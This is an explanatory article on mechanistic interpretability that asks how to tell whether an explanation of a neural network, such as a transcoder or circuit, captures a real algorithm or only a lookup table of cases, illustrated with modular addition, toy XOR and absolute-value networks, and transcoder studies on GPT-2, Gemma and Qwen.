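# How to tell whether a mechanistic explanation of a neural network has found an algorithm or a catalogue of cases

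## What separates a catalogue of cases from an algorithm

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network typically divides it into parts, assigns each part a role and shows how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. Such an explanation can reproduce the behaviour exactly and still explain nothing, because a long enough list of inputs and answers would reproduce it too. That list is a catalogue, which handles inputs one at a time or in small groups. An algorithmic explanation gives a procedure that covers many inputs, including some that nobody used to build the explanation.

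### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and then the weights stay fixed. The network computes in a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer's outputs are called activations, and they vary with the input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

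Anyone with a network's weights can compute every activation exactly and change any of them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to being a physicist who can measure and move every atom in the universe. That physicist would still have to work out why it rains, and someone with full access to a network still has to work out how it produces its outputs.

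Neurons, the individual entries in a layer's activations, make poor parts for an explanation, though they are the natural ones to start from. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to other ways of dividing a network.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature strength that keeps most features at zero on any given input.

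A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it stands in for a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. A network with some of its layers replaced by transcoders is called a replacement model.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, two attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) can together continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. The first head marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find that C followed B earlier.

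Parameter components are pieces of a network's weights that add up to the full weights, and any one input needs only a few of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model of 67 million parameters into simple components. The model used about 10,000 of them overall and an average of 205 at each position in a text.

Researchers fit or select all of these on a particular set of inputs, and they usually interpret the parts afterwards. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) list three stages: decomposition, description of the parts, and validation. They warn that a bad decomposition spoils the other two, because each description can then be correct locally while the whole remains uninformative. A catalogue in which every line is true is an extreme case of this.

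### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p, which is ordinary addition that wraps round to zero on reaching p, illustrates the contrast. Clocks add modulo 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1 (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on the task with p = 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the training set held 30% of them, about 3,830. The network received each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6.

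The catalogue for this task is a table with 12,769 rows, one for each pair. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table can implement any finite function that a cleverer process computes, but the table retrieves its outputs while the other process generates them.

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the same position as 1.

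A network has no angles to add, only coordinates, and it can do the same job with school trigonometry. Write w for 2πk/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on the circle. The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found has three steps:

1. Turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into the pair cos(wb), sin(wb).
2. Combine the pairs with the angle-addition formulas, for instance cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
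3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum.

With 113 points on one circle, the best wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, which leaves little room for error. The network widens this gap by running the procedure on several circles at once, each with its own k, and adding the scores. The numbers come in a different order on each circle, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is further away on others. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These frequencies are largely arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's final frequencies to the random numbers it starts from.

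The circle explains most of the actual network's output. For each of the 12,769 pairs, the network produces 113 scores, or about 1.4 million in all. Nanda and colleagues approximated these scores with a weighted sum of five cosine terms, one per frequency, and accounted for 95% of their variance. The approximation even had a lower error than the network itself on the pairs held back from training. But the remaining 5% is also part of the network's output, and the formula does not describe it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity of networks trained on this task and cites seven studies in support.

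The table and the circle give the same answer for every pair in the table, but they differ in how much it takes to write them down. Doubling p quadruples the number of entries in the table and does not change the circle's three steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of the mathematics of waves, where a few shared harmonic functions can replace the whole p × p table of independent entries.

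### One invented part for every input

A table of cases is clearly not an explanation of how a network works, but other catalogues are harder to recognize. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one that has all the outward features of a proper decomposition.

Suppose we make up one component for each training input x. The component is a small set of weights that, run on its own, gives the same output on x as the full network. We declare it necessary on x and unnecessary on all other inputs. These made-up components will not sum to the network's real weights, so we add one last component equal to the difference and declare it unnecessary on every input.

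The result reproduces the network's output on every training input without error. Its pieces sum to the true weights. It needs a single component per input, which is as sparse as a decomposition can be. For the network of Nanda and colleagues it would consist of some 3,830 components, one per training pair, plus the remainder. And apart from that remainder, which is plain subtraction, its maker never has to look inside the network at all, since the outputs are enough. A completely different network that gave the same outputs would yield the same components. Bushnaq and colleagues call it "a giant lookup table" of the training data, which will not carry over to new inputs and reveals nothing about how the network arrived at its answers. (They rule it out by demanding that one can remove the unnecessary components in any combination without disturbing the output.)

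This is a thought experiment, and no one has seriously proposed such a decomposition. It shows that an explanation can perfectly meet three common standards of quality (accurate reconstruction, sparsity and pieces that add up) and still have no content. Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a decomposition.

### Why matching outputs cannot settle the matter

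The difficulty also arises outside contrived examples. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that for any algorithm and any finite set of inputs, infinitely many other algorithms give the same outputs on that set. Matching outputs is therefore the weakest sense in which two algorithms can be equivalent. The same problem applies to checking an explanation against a list of cases, because the list is finite.

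This freedom shows up in real networks. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with the attention held constant. Both arranged the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention then added angles, as above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other took the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the midpoint's line is enough to determine the sum. This is the Pizza algorithm, named after the slices into which the lines cut the disc. Unlike the Clock, it has a weakness when a and b sit nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint then falls close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

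When both networks answer correctly, we can tell them apart by the scores behind their answers. The Pizza algorithm multiplies each candidate's score by an extra factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite positions on the circle. Working with one circle at a time, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had read about the Clock, saw the circles and checked only the answers would have been fairly confident in the wrong explanation.

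Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that neurons from both kinds of network look qualitatively alike when one relabels the inputs according to each neuron's step size around the circle, so the difference disappears at a coarse enough level of description. The output check is still inadequate, because a memorized table would also pass it.

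### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name the two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, so the values it predicts at each layer should be close to the activations that actually occur. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on transcoders, Olah (2025) describes much the same standard but calls it mechanistic faithfulness, which is the more common term. Olah uses sorting as a comparison, since many procedures produce the same ordered list and the list does not show which one was used.

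An explanation is much less likely to pass a test by accident if the test checks its steps as well as its result. Olah remarks that two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably have to be the same program. A transcoder is under a version of this constraint, since it replaces one layer at a time and has to produce the correct values after each, but Olah shows that its mechanism can still differ from the network's.

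The definition also has a gap. It compares activations over some set of input data, so a table of 12,769 rows that listed every neuron's value along with each answer would match the network at every layer, yet contain no procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply to this, because they also hold that to understand something is to compress it, and that the thing to explain about a network is how it generalizes to inputs it never saw in training. An explanation therefore has to follow the network's own steps and cover more cases than someone put into it.

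Even then, the explanation may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several algorithms whose internal states corresponded to the network's under causal tests.

### When the network is the one that memorizes

A catalogue of cases is sometimes the correct explanation, because networks do sometimes memorize their answers one by one. Olah makes this point about the datapoint feature, a transcoder feature that fires on one particular training input and outputs the stored answer for it. The feature is a faithful description if the underlying network has memorized that input, but otherwise it is an artifact of the transcoder.

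The addition network was in both conditions at different times. Early in training, it answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues showed that the circle mechanism had been growing in the weights before the jump, alongside the memorized answers, which training later removed. If someone had used the circle to explain the early network, it would have correctly predicted the network's answers on all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, but not on most of the other 8,900 or so.

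There are therefore two questions, one about the explanation and one about the network, and four combinations of answers.

| | Explanation is a catalogue | Explanation is an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Network memorizes** | Match: a list of answers describes a store of answers. | Mismatch: it predicts correct answers on new inputs, where the network fails. |
| **Network generalizes** | Mismatch: it fits the listed inputs and omits the procedure that handles all the others. | Match, provided the procedure is the one the network uses. |

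The last cell includes its proviso because of the Clock and the Pizza. Of the two mismatches, ascribing an algorithm to a memorizing network is arguably worse for anyone relying on the explanation, because it gives definite predictions that are false. With a catalogue of a generalizing network, readers can't tell what the network will do next, but they may at least notice that they can't.

### Between the ends

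Few explanations are purely a catalogue or purely an algorithm. Because a + b equals b + a, the table for addition modulo 113 can be cut from 12,769 rows to 6,441. Raising a by one and lowering b by one also leaves the sum unchanged, so every pair can be reduced to one with b = 0. The 113 rows that remain all have the form a + 0 = a. By then the table has become a rule, but there is no obvious point at which it changed.

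School multiplication always combines a look-up table with general rules. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the single-digit multiplication table, with its 100 entries, takes about 700 bits, and that the rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits take about another 100. Together, these about 800 bits are enough to generate all 10,000 products in a 100 × 100 table, and any larger product too. Although the look-up table makes up most of the method's length, the method is an algorithm because the table stays the same size however large the numbers get.

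A network can also hold a set of partial rules, each of which works for some inputs. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4%. Each circle works as a general rule that fails on some pairs, and the other circles make up for most of those failures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", a possibility that matters a good deal for language models.

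Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Gauderis and colleagues define it relative to a chosen set of data and up to a chosen tolerance, and Olah expects it to be a spectrum in practice. Judging an explanation therefore probably means measuring it. Researchers have proposed measuring how many bits the explanation takes to state, how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows, and how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. They have also proposed testing whether interventions on internal values have the effects it implies, and whether explanations fitted to separate sets of inputs combine and carry over to other sets.

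## How a fitted explanation comes to memorize its training inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues made their lookup table on purpose, but ordinary training can produce a milder version. A transcoder is trained to minimize the sum of its error and a penalty on active features, and neither term depends on whether the features resemble the network's own steps. If a feature specific to one or a few inputs lowers that sum, training tends to produce it.

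### The absolute-value experiment

Olah demonstrates this on a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Every number has its own pair of neurons, and no neuron depends on more than one number.

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this network. In the basic version, each number in a training input was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then mixed in one fixed input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], which made up a set fraction of the training data. A different sort of feature appeared, which adds this to the output:

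p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The dot product p · x is the sum of the input's first three numbers, and training sets the scale λ and the threshold b. Suppose, for simplicity, that λ = 1 and b = 2. For the input p, the sum is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct because p has no negative entries. For most other inputs, the sum is below 2 and the feature outputs zero. This is a datapoint feature, and it is unfaithful because the network processes p the same way as any other input.

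When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder had one superfluous feature, and its features for the first three numbers had also rotated so that they no longer fired on p. Someone reading the transcoder would therefore have been wrong about four features and would have concluded that the network handles p by a separate route.

According to Olah, a transcoder can memorize a point p that the network has not memorized only if p recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalizes active features. The faithful solution uses three active features on p, while memorizing p with a dedicated feature uses only one. This lowers the training loss only if active features are penalized, and the total reduction is large enough to justify a dedicated feature only if p recurs often enough. When Olah varied the repetition and the penalty, the amount of memorization followed their product,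 as expected from this reasoning.

To measure that amount, Olah takes what a single feature contributes to the output at p and asks how much better it lines up with p as a whole than with any one of the three numbers:

memorization = ReLU(contribution · p̂ − largest of the contribution's first three entries)

Here p̂ is p scaled to length 1. A datapoint feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of √3 ≈ 1.73 with p̂ and a largest entry of 1, so it scores the difference, 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 0.58 and the same largest entry, so the difference is negative and the ReLU sets the score to zero. The transcoder's total is the sum of its features' scores. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing the repeated point beforehand.

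### Comparing slopes as well as values

The datapoint feature gives exactly the right output at p, so its reconstruction error there is zero and can't be used to detect its fault. The fault appears when p changes slightly. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1, 1, but the datapoint feature, whose sum is now 2.9, returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all such sensitivities at a given input, with one entry for how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has nine ones, as if each output depended on all three inputs. Olah proposes adding the difference to the transcoder's training objective, and calls this Jacobian matching:

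‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding the squares. In the example, the six entries off the diagonal each differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 at a point where the reconstruction error is 0. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of compute, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results. The resulting penalty, ‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖², is proportional to the full penalty on average and takes little compute.

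Comparing Jacobians across many inputs should work for a single ReLU layer because it comes close to comparing the weights themselves. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, and each term is the product of that neuron's output weights and input weights. The comparison also ignores differences that do not affect the layer's output, such as the order of the neurons or a scale factor moved from a neuron's input to its output.

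With the extra penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, but the features for the three numbers in p stayed slightly rotated. Olah presents this as a fix for one toy problem and asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

A transcoder can still satisfy the Jacobian penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights has a large effect on the Jacobian, but if it also has a very negative bias, it is barely active and adds little to a sparsity penalty based on activation strength. Training can use such features to adjust the slopes while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features helps significantly, and suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

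A perfect match to the Jacobian may not be desirable. Networks are thought to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for other things the ten neurons help to represent. The weak directions are a by-product of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be fitting noise.

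### A shortcut past the second layer

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom than Olah's single-layer one because its features can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows how that freedom can let it leave out a step of the computation.

They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

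- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which gives 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight features ever became active, all in the first layer. These eight features form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer in one step. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and set its intermediate values to zero.

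This transcoder therefore represents the final answer as coming straight from the inputs, a path the actual network doesn't have. Removing the network's second-layer neuron leaves nothing to write the final answer, and cutting the connection between the layers also breaks the computation. A per-layer transcoder, which has separate features for each layer that write only to that layer, did better on the same network. Its second-layer features took their input from e, f, g and h alone and fired only when the expression was true.

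No single input recurred more often than the others here, but with only 16 possible inputs, every one is a repeated point, and the sparsity penalty again favours the table. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to further layers adds little or nothing to the penalty. Some transcoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features (the TopK method), so extra outputs add nothing. Others penalize each active feature by the size of its output weights, but they usually join the weights for all layers into one long vector and take its length. By Pythagoras, a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 4. For nine layers the penalties are 3 and 9, so the advantage of using a single feature grows with the number of layers it writes to.

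The shortcut of doing a deep computation in one step usually takes many more features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems might therefore make lookup tables infeasible and force a transcoder to keep the steps apart. They argue only that nothing in the objective favours the true number of steps.

### What the table gets wrong

A made-up example, simpler than the transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained, shows what difference the missing step makes. Take four features, one for each case in which the expression is true:

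- ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3)
- ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

The table's answer is the sum of its features. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the first feature gives 4 − 3 = 1 and the others give 0. If a = b or c = d, no feature gets above 2 − 3 = −1 before the ReLU, so the sum is 0. The table therefore agrees with the network on all 16 inputs.

When a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1, the network computes e = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2, while f, g and h are 0, so it outputs i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. In the table, the first two features give ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0 and the last two are also 0, so the table outputs 0.

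An explanation of the network has to predict what the network does, including its mistakes. The table misses this one, although its answer is arguably better as logic, since c and d are equal and the second XOR ought to be false. The network makes the mistake because its second layer only adds four numbers and subtracts 1, so a large enough gap between a and b can make up for the lack of a gap between c and d. The table has no intermediate numbers to add, so someone who knew only the table would have no reason to expect the mistake.

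The network and the table agree exactly on some new inputs. Let u be the distance between a and b, and v the distance between c and d. If u and v are both at least 1 and within 3 of each other, the network and the table both reduce to ReLU(u + v − 3). A tester who tried only these inputs would find nothing wrong with the table.

A commenter on the study asked for a test of this kind on inputs other than +1 and −1, and added that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the idea of the test but disagreed with the definition, since two networks could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions. That standard is reasonable for a user who wants to forecast behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem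 or retrieves the answer, because that question is about the steps themselves.

Another commenter doubted that the toy result mattered, because one wide layer can compute this function. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps, and that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task.

### Early layers in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

Lange and colleagues could not repeat the toy test on a language model, because nobody knows its true circuits in advance. They looked for a side effect instead. If early features perform computation that belongs to later layers, a cross-layer transcoder should have many active features in its early layers and few in its late ones.

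They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens of web text and about 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which was otherwise trained the same way, the number of active features was similar across layers. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-2's first layer just needs more features.

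They traced which features contributed to the top prediction of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a few dozen prompts. The contributions accumulated steadily from the first layer to the last with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2 because the two types of Gemma transcoder came from different teams, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

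Newer results on a larger model complicate the account of Lange and colleagues. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. They allowed 360 active features per token in total and let training distribute them over the layers. The first layers received more than expected, given how easy they are to reconstruct. Layer 3, for example, got 13.8, while the last layer got 0.9. Features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last ones, so this much fits the account of Lange and colleagues, whom Zhuo and colleagues cite.

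But the largest share went to the middle of the network, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. A transcoder with a different sparsity method peaked in the same layer. The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues limited every layer to ten features, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 was left unexplained, compared with about 5 to 12% in the first few layers. Over layers 5 to 27, a layer's share of features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard it was to reconstruct. The early-layer bias is therefore probably real, but in this model it did not leave the middle layers short of features, and an uneven distribution is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

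There is also a legitimate reason for cross-layer transcoders to write to much later layers. Sometimes several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, and listing it once makes the circuit smaller and clearer, which was the original purpose of the design. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look just like a shortcut that skips layers 1 to 9. They suspect that the current design cannot provide both the compact description and the guarantee of faithfulness.

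### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The choice of tool can determine whether a model appears to memorize. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT licence, a short legal text attached to much open-source software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features. One draws on features for software licences and for the phrase "and/or", and promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they produce "sell". A few direct connections from words specific to the licence may carry a memorized component. On this account, the model's general knowledge of grammar stays active, and memorization adds a correction.

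The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature for "sell" and another that fires at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both drew mainly on features in the first two layers that either identify single tokens or fire all the time. The transcoder had no counterpart to the present-tense features. According to this explanation, the model looks up the licence text without using general grammar.

Lange and colleagues then checked whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired at the expected positions in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers pushed the features in the negative direction while the model read the licence, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented licence moved the predictions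 towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

This is good evidence that the features stand for something the model can use on many kinds of text. If they had fired only on the licence, a cross-layer transcoder could fairly have merged them into a feature for the licence as a whole. The evidence is weaker on how the model normally arrives at "sell", because a push can change a prediction through a route that contributes little without it. Lange and colleagues call the case suggestive and say that the cross-layer transcoder might be right. The model could store the licence as a shallow lookup table, in which case the intermediate structure is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

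A commenter also found the case unconvincing because it might be just one feature that one transcoder happened to miss. Lange replied that this was the point, since the training objective encourages the transcoder to miss middle-layer features, and that the team was working on further cases. Lange added that they could not yet explain why cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized sequences, which ought to be the easiest for a lookup table. The licence example therefore leaves the question about the network open, but it does show that a reader with only one of the two tools would have reached a definite answer that depended on which tool they had.

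### How much of a transcoder matches its network

In one explanation of addition, each entry in the catalogue covers a small group of inputs. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a note from Anthropic by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that their transcoders broke addition up into features for particular sums, such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where the last digit of the sum is 5. They consider this description accurate in a sense, but think it misses the geometric structure that other research points to. They also estimate that a transcoder would need an astronomical number of features to describe all of a model's computation this way.

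Adding features did not bring Lindsey and colleagues' transcoders closer to the network's mechanism either. When they compared Jacobians on an 18-layer model, the agreement appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the difficulty is that each active feature contributes a single direction of response, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in its input in at most 50 independent ways, however many features it has in total.

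Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied which features are responsible for the agreement that does exist. They worked on MLPs, the transformer layers that process each position separately and that transcoders normally replace. Across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found many features that are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In a transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up about 9% of the features but 64% of all activations.

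They then scored the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction and 0 is no relation. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, and all the remaining features together scored about 0.05. In the later layers of the three Gemma models they tested, keeping only the most active neurons beat the transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2.

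The plain neurons have a natural advantage in this comparison, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and keeping the strongest neurons keeps the largest terms. The split inside the transcoder is more informative. It indicates that most of the learned features reproduce the layer's outputs but not how those outputs respond to changes in the input. Datapoint features do the same, but these learned features aren't necessarily entries in a catalogue. Some could be faithful combinations of many neurons that a comparison of slopes detects poorly.

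Retraining gives a second indication. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both transcoders, close to the 20,480 neuron directions in the layer (10,240 neurons, each with a positive and a negative side). With another training method, a larger share recurred, about 67,000 of 262,000. Only a minority of these were neuron copies, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other recurring features.

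Transcoders do better than neurons in some comparisons. They reconstruct the layer's output more accurately, and they have features for specific word pairs such as "social security". When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best single feature for each of 1,500 pairs, the feature's strongest example contained the pair 76% of the time for the Gemma transcoder and almost never for neurons. For addition, however, the neuron copies seem to matter most. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies of known arithmetic neurons cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

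This mostly concerns per-layer transcoders. A preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the worry about shortcuts, but a feature that several layers build up together would show the same pattern.

### A language model whose parts are known

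Real models do not come with a list of their true parts to compare an explanation with. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a language model with such a list. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on their output at any position, which forces the neurons to specialize. In one test, a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict when the neuron fires. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model of equal quality and 0.5 for guessing.

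Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output weights. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect copy. The best match among 8,192 random directions in the model's 256-dimensional space would be about 0.24. The transcoder stayed ahead when they changed the number of active features or the sparsity method, running each variation with three random seeds.

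They read this as support for methods that imitate a computation over methods that only reconstruct its result, and the comparison clearly favours transcoders. For judging explanations, though, the transcoder's errors are at least as interesting as its lead. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, and it could have learned an exact copy of the layer, yet its features were on average well short of the true ones. That average can hide a mixture of near-perfect copies and complete misses, and a five-layer model of children's stories has a limited range of things to represent. Still, the result provides a measured example of what the toy examples could only suggest, that an explanation can have a very low error and the wrong parts.

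### Warning signs and possible fixes

Several symptoms should make a reader suspicious of an explanation built on transcoders, but none is conclusive alone because each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A feature fires strongly on one passage only, and the passage recurs in the transcoder's training data | Datapoint feature | The network memorized the passage too |
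| Early layers have many more active features than late ones | Shortcuts past later layers | The early layers are harder to reconstruct |
| A layer has no active features although its neurons are clearly active | A missing step | The neurons do not affect this output |
| Nearly all paths start at features for single tokens and lead straight to the answer | A lookup from tokens to answers | The network does look it up |
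| The transcoder's Jacobian is far from the layer's | Right outputs by another mechanism | Superposition blurs the comparison |
| A feature vanishes when one retrains from a different random start | An accident of training | A real concept, divided up differently |

Training a per-layer transcoder on the same model helps with the second row, because it shows how many features each layer needs when no feature can write to later layers. To test for a missing step, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between two layers for the feature in question. The behaviour should survive the cut if the layers were only strengthening the same feature, and fail if the later layer was transforming what the earlier one computed.

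Lange and colleagues considered the most promising remedy to be a sparsity penalty that applies separately to each layer a feature writes to. The penalty for writing to four layers would then be 4 instead of 2, and the reduced penalty for shortcuts would disappear. They had not tried this when they proposed it. Hansen, who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models, reported in a comment that a small experiment with this penalty made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. It also made activation strengths vary more, which complicated training. This is one informal trial, and it measured the spread of features, not faithfulness, but it counts against the idea that the reduced penalty alone causes the imbalance.

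Lange and colleagues had not tested their other three proposals either. The first is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five would cut the connections between layers from over 3,000 to about 400 and save a lot of computation, but shortcuts within the window would remain possible. The second is to reward features whose activity follows that of actual neurons in their layer. The third, a direct penalty on uneven layers, seems the least attractive because it could force a transcoder to create spurious features for layers that do very little.

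Two changes to the transcoder have been tested more fully. In one, Lindsey and colleagues replaced single-direction features with transforms, each of which activates on certain inputs and multiplies them by a matrix. In principle, one transform could cover many sums that would otherwise each need their own feature. The transforms matched the network's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and their match held up better as size increased. However, they are harder to interpret, and some had no clear role.

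Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each feature's input weights close to those of a neuron. In one large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose input weights ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. They leave open whether the resulting features are faithful to the computation. Jacobian matching addresses faithfulness more directly, and it removed the memorized point in Olah's toy network. Bushnaq and colleagues take the more radical approach of dividing up the network's own weights, so there is no substitute layer to memorize anything.

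## Measuring the length of an explanation

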